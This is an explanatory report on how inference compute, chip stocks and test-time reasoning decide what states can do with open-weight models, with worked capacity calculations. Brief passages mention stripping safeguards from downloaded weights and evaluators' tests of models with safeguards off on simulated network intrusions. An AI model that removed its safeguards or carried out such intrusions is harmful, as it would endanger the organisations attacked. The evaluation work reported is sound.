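# Inference Compute and Deployment Scale as a National Advantage When Model Weights Are Public

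## What do open weights give a state, and what do they leave out?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers (called parameters) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model without asking the developer. In July 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and in October the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4, which has one trillion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

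Once a strong model is public, every state can have the same one. Xinhua, China's state news agency, presents this as good news for poorer countries, describing the Chinese releases in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) as a way to bridge a global "intelligence gap". Some analysts in the United States and Britain instead expect the gap to shift to how many copies of the model a state can run, how long each copy can work on a problem, and how quickly firms, ministries and armies put the copies to use. On that view, most states start far behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what AI sovereignty can mean for smaller powers, reports that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

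The disagreement depends on the difference between making a model and running one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into a development phase and a deployment phase. During development, the maker trains the model by passing enormous quantities of data through it and adjusting its weights. Deployment consists of inference, or running the finished model to produce output. A model takes in and produces text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and each new token requires another pass of arithmetic through the weights. The developer therefore pays for training once, while whoever runs the model pays for inference with every token. An instance is one running copy of the model working on one task at a given moment, so a state that wants a thousand tasks done at the same time needs a thousand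 instances.

Sastry and colleagues point out that a trained model is easy to share and that one person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. Chips are physical objects, and a chip that is busy with one user's request is not free for another's. Lennart Heim, a co-author of that paper, said in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is "just a file".

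### What arrives with the download

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants free use of the weights, configuration files and accompanying code. A state that downloads them gets the finished model but not necessarily the means to reproduce it. The definition of "open-weight" in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does not require a developer to release the training data or training code, or to disclose how it filtered the data.

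A state also gains independence from the supplier. It can run the model on machines with no connection to any outside network, which matters for secret work. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the US government can run them in classified settings without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy.

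A state that relies on a closed foreign model can suddenly lose access to it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, that it needed a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and the more widely used of the two models came back to them only on 1 July. Nobody can withdraw open weights in this way once a ministry has them on its own servers. But this protects only the version the ministry already has. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict later generations of Chinese models, which would leave a state that had relied on them with an ageing one.

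Finally, open weights leave a state free to train the model further on its own language, law or military manuals, and to remove the developer's safeguards. But permission to adapt a model does not give a state the ability to do so. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that running a foreign model cheaply does not teach a country to train one, or to adapt one to its own institutions and rules.

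The download leaves out nearly everything physical and organisational, including chips, electricity, buildings, staff, and integration, which is the work of building a model into an organisation's data, software, rules and daily routine. Serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests, is a partial exception because good versions of it are also free. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a ready-made recipe for running Kimi K3 on one such program, was published when the weights came out. But it requires a special build of the software, and it warns that K3 occasionally produces requests to outside tools in a format the software does not expect, so operators should check each request and retry the faulty ones. An organisation needs engineers who can handle such problems, and most governments are short of them.

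### The hardware for one copy

The equipment needed to run one copy of a model depends partly on how much memory its weights take up. At 8 bits, each parameter takes up one byte. The H200, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, has 141 GB of fast memory, and the standard server holds eight of these chips.

1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

8 chips × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

A trillion-parameter model fits in the fast memory of one eight-chip server, with about 128 GB left over. The weights have to be in this memory rather than on a disk because the chips read them again for every token.

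In practice the fit is too tight for comfortable use, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, written for K3's trillion-parameter predecessor, gives sixteen H200s, or two servers, as the smallest workable unit for texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Developers can shrink the weights by storing them less precisely. Moonshot published K3 mostly at about 4 bits per parameter, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 TB. AMD (2026), a rival of Nvidia, loaded that file onto a single server with eight MI355X chips, which AMD sells, and ran the model on 1,319 school mathematics problems. It made no claim about speed. The vLLM recipe also gives a minimum of eight chips, in this case Nvidia's newer GB300s, and recommends several servers for production traffic.

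K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits most of its weights into blocks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, or about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. This greatly reduces arithmetic but saves no memory, because all the experts must stay loaded in case the next token needs different ones. A model's total size therefore determines the minimum hardware needed to run it, while the number of active parameters has more to do with how much work that hardware can do.

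The hardware needed to run one copy of a smaller model costs even less. Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, in October 2026. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* reports the company's claim that two linked Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each can run it. In February 2026, Alibaba published small Qwen3.5 models in compressed versions for local machines, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites them as evidence that meaningful access no longer requires powerful computing. This seems right for a single copy, which any state and most universities can afford.

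Free weights don't lower the cost of running many instances of a model, which grows roughly in step with their number. One set of weights in memory can serve several instances at the same time, and AMD's test configuration allowed up to 64 tasks at once on its eight chips. Even on the generous assumption that such a server could run all 64 at a useful speed, a million instances would take about 15,600 servers and 125,000 chips. Ten million would take 1.25 million chips, along with the buildings and electricity. These figures are illustrative, and real ones vary widely with the model and the task.

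Xinhua reports that downloads of Chinese open-weight language models have passed 10 billion worldwide. The argument that deployment scale is a national advantage depends on how much work the models do after they are downloaded, which download counts don't measure.

### The argument from scale

The argument has four premises:

1. The best public models are close to the best models anywhere.
2. A state's effective capability, meaning what it can accomplish with a model in total, depends on how many copies it runs, how much computation it spends on each task, and how far its institutions have integrated the model into their work.
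3. Published weights supply none of these.
4. States hold very unequal stocks of chips, and this will continue.

If all four hold, the margin between states with access to the same public models lies in scale.

The clearest statement comes from *Chinese AI Will Match America's* by Heim, who in April 2025 led the compute team at the Technology and Security Policy Center of RAND, an American policy research organisation. He predicted that Chinese models would probably equal American ones within the year, and told American policymakers not to panic when that happened. The essay is about models that China builds itself and hardly mentions open weights. Its reasoning easily extends to them, though, because it requires only that the two sides have models of similar quality, and downloading a model is the cheapest way to achieve that.

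Heim compares computing power to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one excellent flagship product, and a country with fewer chips can still train one excellent model, because even American companies spend only a fraction of their computing power on training their best models. But the smaller firm cannot produce in volume. A rival with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over far more output, sells more cheaply and has capacity left to try new products. Heim uses this comparison to explain how China can publish competitive models while having fewer leading companies, running fewer experiments and serving fewer users.

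Heim then turns from products to labour. He suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees", remote colleagues whom nobody has met in person. The number an economy can employ depends directly on its computing power. Heim put American computing power at about ten times China's, so American firms and laboratories could assign about ten times as many of these workers to jobs such as finding drugs, planning logistics, running robots and doing AI research. In the ChinaTalk interview, he had described how such a lead might reinforce itself. A company that can support one million users while its competitor supports ten million collects less data and revenue, and so buys fewer chips for the next round.

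The chart in RAND's republished version of the essay, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), gives the United States 77 per cent of computing capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about 6.4 rather than ten. Either ratio would support Heim's argument, and both describe early 2025.

The premise that weights contain no chips or trained staff is true almost by definition, but the claim that public models are close to the best needs more qualification. In July 2026, according to Xinhua, Kimi K3 ranked third on the general index of the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind two closed American models. Fifteen months after Heim's forecast, China's leading open model was therefore near the top but had not drawn level. Moonshot AI's own comparison, in *Kimi K3*, gives the model 93.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (92.6) and OpenAI's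 GPT-5.6 Sol (94.1). On a harder physics test, K3 scored 23.4 against their 28.6 and 32.3. British and American government evaluators found a wider gap in hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times.

Moonshot also obtained every published K3 score at the highest of the model's three settings for how much it reasons before answering. More reasoning produces more tokens and takes more time on the chips. A state that has only enough compute to run most of its work at the lowest setting should not expect those scores on that work, even though it downloaded the same weights as everyone else.

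The premise about total achievement is harder to judge because "virtual employees" is a comparison, not a measurement. Ten times as many workers rarely produce ten times as much, and they produce nothing extra if no one has work ready for them. In the same ChinaTalk interview, the historian Chris Miller mentioned reports that AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. This would be odd if China lacked chips, and he thought it might point to weak demand instead. Heim is also cautious, writing that the true measure of leadership "might" lie in deployment and that the American advantage will count if the country uses it strategically.

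Heim's own essay contains some of the best evidence for doubting that chips will remain unequally held. He recounts how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made around three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of US export controls. Those dies were enough for computing power equal to about one million of Nvidia's H100 chips. He also lists several other failures of these controls. A lead that depends partly on keeping chips from a rival will last only as long as the controls are enforced effectively.

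Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, reached a related conclusion without starting from rivalry between states. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) asks what changes if developers improve their models mainly by having them compute for longer on each task instead of training larger ones. When the improvement comes from training, the developer has already paid for it, and users of a published model get it for free. When it comes from extra inference, users have to pay for it on every task. Open or stolen weights would then be worth less, because whoever held them would still have to pay to run the model. The same stock of chips would also serve far fewer tasks at once.

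Ord offers this as a scenario, not a forecast, in which training stalls at around the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The abstract of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the version on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is milder than the original and says extra inference would only "somewhat lower" the importance of open weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that the effect runs the other way, because extra inference lets a weaker model match a stronger one, within limits, and so narrows the gap between open and closed models. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because extra inference can bring a public model closer to the best closed ones only for users who have the chips to run it. For a state without those chips, the same model falls further behind.

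## How many copies of a model can a stock of chips run?

The number of copies a chip can run depends on the model, the length of the texts, how fast each copy has to work and how well engineers have set up the software. In one 2026 benchmark, a new Nvidia chip ran about forty times as many copies of the same open model as a chip from the previous generation. Much of this variation comes from how a chip processes each request.

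### How a chip answers a request

Suppose an official gives a model a 6,000-word report and asks for a summary. The serving software first passes the whole report through the model, a stage called prefill. The chips can work on all the report's tokens at the same time because the text already exists. In the next stage, decode, the model produces the summary one token at a time. The chips can't start on the tenth token until they have the ninth, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

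A chip has to move weights from its memory to its processors before it can use them, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do this. During prefill, the chip fetches the weights once and uses them for thousands of tokens, so the speed of the arithmetic is usually the limit. During decode for a single user, it has to fetch the weights again for every token. It spends most of its time moving data, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.

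*InferenceX Articles*, a collection from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives an example of how bandwidth caps the speed of one conversation. GLM-5 is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the chips must move about 21 GB of weights for every token. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips can move 64 TB per second.

64,000 GB per second ÷ 21 GB per token ≈ 3,047 tokens per second

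Faster arithmetic would not raise this ceiling. Real systems run far below it, because starting and synchronising thousands of small operations also takes time. With 8-bit weights, which halve the ceiling, the fastest result on such a server was 340 tokens per second for one user with a long prompt.

Chipmakers have begun to build different chips for prefill and decode. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processors but different memory bandwidth: 1.6 TB per second for prefill and 4 TB per second for decode. Huawei has little access to high-bandwidth memory, so it reserves its supply for the chips that need it most.

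### Many conversations on one chip

One conversation leaves most of a chip idle, so the serving software groups many conversations into a batch and uses each read of the weights from memory for all of them. Larger batches raise the chip's total output but slow each conversation. In one SemiAnalysis test, raising each user's speed about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each chip's total output about thirtyfold, from 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

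*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) shows the same trade-off between speed and the number of conversations a chip can handle. Tightening the limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token cut the conversations each chip handled at once from 96 to eight, and its output from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second.

Memory also limits the size of a batch. A model computes intermediate results for each token and needs them again for every later token. To avoid recomputing them, the software keeps these results in a part of the chip's memory called the KV cache. Each conversation needs its own cache, which grows with every token, so fewer conversations fit in a batch when they are longer.

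This matters most for agents, instances that carry out a task over many steps and use outside tools such as a code editor. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of how many agents a system can serve, describes coding agents that run for hundreds of turns and routinely carry more than 100,000 tokens of history. Keeping that history in the cache takes a lot of memory but saves the chips from reprocessing all of it at each turn.

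Memory left over after loading a model's weights can increase how many tokens a chip processes. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 have the same memory bandwidth, but the GB300 has 1.5 times the memory (288 GB against 192 GB) and 1.5 times the arithmetic speed at 4 bits. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared them on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At 27 tokens per second per user, the GB300 processed 2.83 times as many tokens as the GB200, far more than the 1.5-fold differences would suggest. The model's weights fill about 800 GB, which leaves about 736 GB free on eight GB200s and 1,504 GB on eight GB300s. The extra memory allowed larger prefill batches, which kept the decode chips supplied with work.

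Mixture-of-experts models also need large batches to run efficiently. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different users' tokens need different experts, so the chips have to fetch more of the model as the batch grows, and it takes many more users to get the same benefit from batching. Engineers get around this by spreading the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds a few experts and handles every request that needs them. This works only if the chips can exchange data very quickly. In the systems SemiAnalysis tested, the links inside a 72-chip rack were 18 times faster than the network outside it. A state whose chips are in scattered eight-chip servers will therefore run fewer copies per chip than one with the same chips in full racks.

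### Two states with the same model

The number of instances that a state can run at once follows from four quantities:

instances = chips × share used for inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per instance

Suppose State A has one million GB300 chips and State B has 100,000. Both download DeepSeek V4 Pro and use half their chips to run it. SemiAnalysis measured 6,182 tokens per second per chip when each user received 27 tokens per second. That total includes prompt tokens. Each test request had 8,192 prompt tokens and 1,024 answer tokens, so only one token in nine was output.

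6,182 ÷ 9 ≈ 687 output tokens per second per chip

State A: 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 687 ÷ 27 ≈ 12.7 million instances

State B: 100,000 × 0.5 × 687 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.27 million instances

Mistakenly using the total of 6,182, which counts both input and output, would give State A about 115 million instances. Published throughput figures often mix the two, so estimates of national capacity can easily be wrong by a factor of nine.

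All else equal, ten times the chips can run ten times the copies. But the two token figures depend on each other, because a chip can run fewer copies when each one is faster. The next table repeats the calculation at other speeds, using throughput that SemiAnalysis interpolated between its measurements.

| Tokens per second per instance | Output tokens per second per chip | Instances per chip | State A | State B |
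|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,179 | 74 | 36.8 million | 3.7 million |
| 20 | 1,045 | 52 | 26.1 million | 2.6 million |
| 27 | 687 | 25 | 12.7 million | 1.3 million |
| 32 | 397 | 12 | 6.2 million | 0.6 million |
| 36 | 226 | 6 | 3.1 million | 0.3 million |

Making each copy 2.25 times faster, from 16 to 36 tokens per second, cuts the number of copies the same chips can run by a factor of nearly twelve. State B could run more copies than State A, with 3.7 million slow ones against 3.1 million fast ones. State A would still produce about twice as much text per second, so a count of copies means little without their speed.

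The share of chips used for inference is the input that a government or company can change most quickly. DeepSeek's service moved servers back to research and training at night, according to DeepSeek figures repeated in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Open weights help the smaller state because a state that downloads its models doesn't have to use chips to train them. If State B used 90 per cent of its chips for inference and State A only 30 per cent, State B would run 2.3 million instances at 27 tokens per second and State A would run 7.6 million. State A would have ten times as many chips as State B but run only a little over three times as many copies.

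State A's lead would be larger if State B had older chips. With GB200s instead of GB300s, State B could run about 450,000 instances, and State A's lead would grow to 28 times. The gap is wider still in the agent benchmark. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, both running DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, half of State B's chips would serve 70,000 agents if they were H200s, against almost 29 million for State A. This comparison probably overstates the newer chip's advantage, because Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 set-up, while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. The two companies also describe the test's minimum speed differently. Nvidia gives it as 30 tokens per second, while the benchmark's launch article lists its slowest level as 20.

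The GB300 served 57.5 agents in this test but only about 25 instances in the table because the tests measure different work. The agent benchmark allowed speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. SemiAnalysis had turned it off. Agents also reuse most of their history from the cache and often aren't generating anything. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* simulates a pause after each use of a tool, typically about one second, during which the chip can serve other agents.

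Within weeks, software can change how many copies a state's existing chips can run. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that B200 throughput rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in the six weeks after DeepSeek V4 Pro came out. Most such improvements went into free serving software, which State B could download as easily as the weights. Throughput can also depend heavily on which serving program an operator picks. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, each chip processed 1,599 tokens per second when users received 50 each, and 2,742 when they received 75. Faster service should reduce the total, but the firm had used a different program for the higher speed.

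The choice of model matters about as much. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that 288 GB300 chips produced 1.56 million tokens per second running the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in the benchmark's server mode. That is 5,400 per chip, nearly eight times the figure for V4 Pro in the worked example. The two tests used different requests, so model size accounts for only part of the difference. Still, a state that could use a smaller model for routine work could run far more copies.

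DeepSeek's production figures allow the formula to be checked against real customer use. Atlas Cloud reports that DeepSeek produced 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H800 chips. That is 1.94 million tokens per second from 1,814 chips. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so the service was generating about 93,000 answers at once, or roughly 51 per chip. About 1,800 older chips were therefore enough for a large public service, but a state that wanted millions of copies working all day would need many times more.

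### Estimates of an AI workforce

To turn instances into workers, an estimate also needs an exchange rate between tokens and human labour. Published estimates use very different rates.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. GovAI's version of Ord's paper also attributes to him an estimate that AI systems work 10 to 100 times faster than people. At those speeds, one million copies would do as much work as 10 to 100 million people, if they could do the same jobs. The estimate of millions of copies is for one company's training cluster, so it doesn't measure what a country could run.

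*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI alone had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, "but only on a narrow set of tasks". Epoch AI, the publisher, calls this a "speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation". The figure is the number of people who would be needed to do the same work, counting only tasks that AI can already do. Most employees also do many things that AI can't, so these digital workers are not equivalent to tens of millions of employees.

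*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, gives a much lower figure of about 6.8 million AI workers that the world could support in early 2026. It counts one worker as 57.6 million output tokens a month, or 100 tokens a second for 160 working hours. It assumes that commercial services use only half their capacity so that they can handle busy periods. One of its three methods starts from AI providers' revenue, about $90 billion a year, and calculates how many workers that would pay for. This method measures what customers were buying, while Denain and colleagues estimate what OpenAI's hardware could do, which probably explains part of the difference.

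One instance producing 27 tokens per second day and night produces about 70 million tokens a month, the output of 1.2 workers by 01.me's definition. At half capacity, State A's 12.7 million instances in the worked example would therefore count as fewer than 8 million workers. Someone who assumed that a worker needs only ten tokens per second could count ten times as many workers on the same chips.

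AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about one million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed with only 6 per cent of its computing power. On paper, that equals the thinking of 50 million people, all of it spent on AI research. The forecast is much less certain than a calculation from measured throughput because it depends on large future gains in model efficiency.

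### When each task needs a hundred times more

All these numbers depend on the amount of computation assumed per task, which would rise steeply in Ord's scenario of longer reasoning. He writes that if a task takes a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. On its first day, a new model that relied on this extra inference could then take on only 1 per cent as many tasks as an equally capable model that had gained its ability in training.

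The chips still produce the same number of tokens per second, but every task takes a hundred times as many. State A's 12.7 million instances would do the work that 127,000 did before, and State B's 1.27 million would do the work of 12,700. Alternatively, the number of copies can be held fixed and each treated as a hundred times slower. A copy that had worked at 10 to 100 times human speed would then work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed. Ord points out that either description gives the same fall in "human-days-equivalent of AI work each day".

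State A still has ten times as many copies as State B, but what each can do with them changes. State A could give an assistant to each of 127,000 researchers and engineers, while State B, with 12,700 assistants, would have to choose among its ministries, universities and armed forces. Ord adds that the first systems to match people at a job might cost more to run than employing people. In that case even State A would use them only where human experts were very scarce.

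Few states would spend a hundred times more on every task, and Ord himself notes that users can save the extra computation for hard problems. If only one task in a hundred gets a hundred times the inference, the average task costs about twice as much:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99

The number of copies then falls by half instead of 99 per cent. The effect Ord describes weakens a state more when more of its tasks need the extra reasoning.

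### Do more copies get more done?

Heim's argument requires that ten times as many AI workers get much more done. On a single project they often won't, because some steps have to wait for others. Engineers describe this limit with Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n copies divide the rest perfectly, the project speeds up by this factor:

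speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 5 per cent of a project has to be done in sequence, ten copies finish it 6.9 times faster than one copy, a hundred finish it 16.8 times faster, and a thousand finish it 19.6 times faster. The speedup can't exceed 20 times, however many copies run. The sequential share is often much larger than 5 per cent when a project depends on the physical world. For example, a thousand copies can propose drugs more quickly than ten, but patients in a clinical trial take just as long to respond.

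Amdahl's law limits how much extra copies can speed up any one project, but a country has many projects. If a tax office has a million letters to answer and no answer depends on another, ten times as many copies can answer them ten times as fast. A country with more chips therefore gains most when it has many separate tasks, and least when it wants to finish one big project sooner.

Copies that work together also have to keep each other informed, which takes computation. Suppose each agent in a team writes a 500-token update and reads everyone else's. In a team of ten, the agents write 5,000 tokens and read 45,000. In a team of a hundred, they write 50,000 and read almost five million. The team is ten times as large but does about a hundred times as much reading, and the chips must process all of it as prefill and hold it in memory. Managers usually avoid this problem by dividing people into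 small groups and passing on only summaries, and the same method works for agents. But summaries leave things out, so one group may repeat or contradict another's work.

People also have to check much of the work. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Suppose each instance in the worked example finishes six four-hour tasks a day, and half of them need thirty minutes of a person's time. State B's 1.27 million instances would finish about 7.6 million tasks a day and need about 240,000 people. State A would need 2.4 million. If each state had only 500,000 people who could do this, State A could complete 16 million tasks a day, although its chips could handle 76 million. With ten times as many chips as State B, it would finish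 only about twice as much work. This limit should ease as agents become more reliable, which would help the state with more chips most.

Diminishing returns to extra workers would reduce State A's advantage only slightly at first, because AI workers would join a much larger human workforce. Economists often assume that, with buildings and machines fixed, output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power of about 0.6, so ten times as many workers produce about four times as much. If each state had 100 million human workers and each instance could do one person's job, State B's labour force would grow by 1.3 per cent and State A's by 12.7 per cent. Output would then rise by about 0.8 per cent in State B and 7.4 per cent in State A, so State A's gain would still be nearly ten times State B's.

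Returns fall faster if all the new workers do the same few jobs, as they would if Denain and colleagues are right about the narrow set of tasks. In an occupation with five million people, the same calculation gives output gains of about 15 per cent for State B and 113 per cent for State A. State A's advantage drops below eightfold, and it would be smaller still if customers did not want twice as much of what the occupation produces.

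## How much does extra thinking time improve a model?

A state with spare chips can have each copy of a model spend more computation on its task instead of running more copies. How much this helps depends heavily on the task. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra settled one unsolved mathematical conjecture in all six attempts, but none of 56 others in 172 attempts.

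### Ways to spend more on one task

The most common way to give a model more thinking time is to let it reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text it works from, so it can split a problem into parts, catch an error and start again. Developers usually let users choose how much the model reasons, with settings such as low, medium and high. Chips generate reasoning tokens by ordinary decoding, just like answer tokens. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer produces about a hundred times as many tokens as one that gives a 200-token answer directly.

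An operator can also run the same model on the same task many times. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ, and the operator needs a way to choose among them. If the task is to write a computer program, automatic tests can reject the attempts that fail. When no automatic check is available, the operator can keep the most common answer. The attempts can all run at once, so a state with enough free chips can finish fifty in about the time one takes.

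A model's attempts at a problem become more useful when each starts from what went wrong in the last. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes refinement loops, in which a system writes a program to solve one puzzle, gets a signal about how well it worked, and revises it. The paper calls these loops the defining theme of a 2025 competition on abstract puzzles, in which the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 per cent.

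Agents combine these methods. A coding agent writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, sometimes for days. Each call to the model can involve long reasoning, as Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap*.

### Repeated attempts with a reliable checker

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent of one another, and a checker always recognises a right answer. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

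1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and at least one of fifty succeeds 92 per cent of the time. Extra attempts can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails at a task into one that nearly always succeeds, without any change to its weights. The operator can stop at the first success, so a limit of fifty attempts uses only about 18 on average. If the chance of success on each attempt is zero, though, more attempts don't help.

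Real attempts are not independent in the way the formula assumes. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29 per cent of 290 very hard mathematics problems in a single run and 46 per cent in at least one of 32 runs. If each run had an independent 29 per cent chance at every problem, 32 runs would almost certainly solve all 290. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5.

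This happens because p varies from problem to problem. GPT-5 could solve some of the 290 problems almost every time, and the first few runs solved those. On others its chance was close to zero. If you don't know which kind of problem you have, the attempts are correlated, meaning they tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a model that misreads a question the same way each time will still be wrong on the fiftieth attempt.

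Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another hundred times on each of ten of the unsolved problems, and it solved none. This doesn't prove that p was zero. According to a note in the article, if a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, p is about 0.1 per cent. The model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and an operator with a budget would give up long before then.

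A newer model can solve more problems than an older one does over many attempts. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had access to and 42 per cent of the rest, or about half overall. GPT-5 solved fewer across all 32 of its runs combined.

### When nothing can check the answer

Most government and office work cannot be checked automatically. No program can confirm, for example, that a policy memo gives good advice. An operator can still run the model many times and choose the most common answer, but this vote only reinforces whatever the model already tends to answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 independent attempts is right 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If the model is right only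 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 25 per cent of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further. On a task the model gets right 5 per cent of the time, fifty attempts would usually produce a correct answer that a checker could identify, but a vote would usually pick a wrong one, unless the wrong answers were so scattered that the right one was still the most common.

A checker that makes mistakes also limits the gain. Suppose a checker approves every right answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right, a thousand attempts would give about 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones, and the checker would approve all the right ones and about 48 of the wrong ones. Only about half of the approved answers would be right, and making ten thousand attempts wouldn't change that proportion. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, the checker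 would approve about one right answer and 50 wrong ones per thousand attempts. Harder tasks therefore need more accurate checkers, and using extra chips to make more attempts can't make up for a poor one.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, used results from AlphaCode, a program-writing system from Google's DeepMind, to estimate how much training compute extra inference can replace. More attempts kept improving AlphaCode's results when it could test every one, but the gains eventually stopped when it had to choose ten to submit. They estimated that when answers are easy to check, up to a million times more inference could replace a thousand times more training. When answers are hard to check, inference could replace at most ten times more training, which would take about 28 times more inference.

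The million-fold figure is weak evidence. Villalobos and Atkinson got it by extending their curve to twice the range of their data, and they had low confidence in it. On an easier mathematics test, gains levelled off even when checking answers took no compute. They expected few economically important tasks to have checks that take little compute, though they thought hacking and chip design might.

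### Swapping training for inference

OpenAI made inference-time reasoning widely known in September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. The announcement included a chart of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose with more training by trial and error, and with more computation by the finished model on each question. The chart's compute axes were logarithmic, so each step along them multiplied the compute.

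Villalobos and Atkinson had already estimated how much training such extra inference could replace. For most language tasks, they expected 10 to 100 times more inference to save about ten times the training compute. Turned around, ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more training, which is how GovAI's version of Ord's paper puts it, adding that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In his original essay, Ord suggests a rule of thumb:

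effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a hundred times more inference improves a model about as much as 25 times more training. Ord warns against relying heavily on the rule, because the benefit of extra inference depends so much on the task. He also reports that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute on a test of abstract puzzles as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without its score leveling off. But o3 was also newer and better trained, so the extra compute explains only part of its higher score.

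More recent data broadly support the 2023 estimate. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared many models' scores with the tokens they used. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about a tenth as much compute as others could match their score, but needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts give about 14 times. Both figures fall within the range of 10 to 100. The difference in compute may be smaller, since a model trained with less compute is often smaller and so uses less compute per token.

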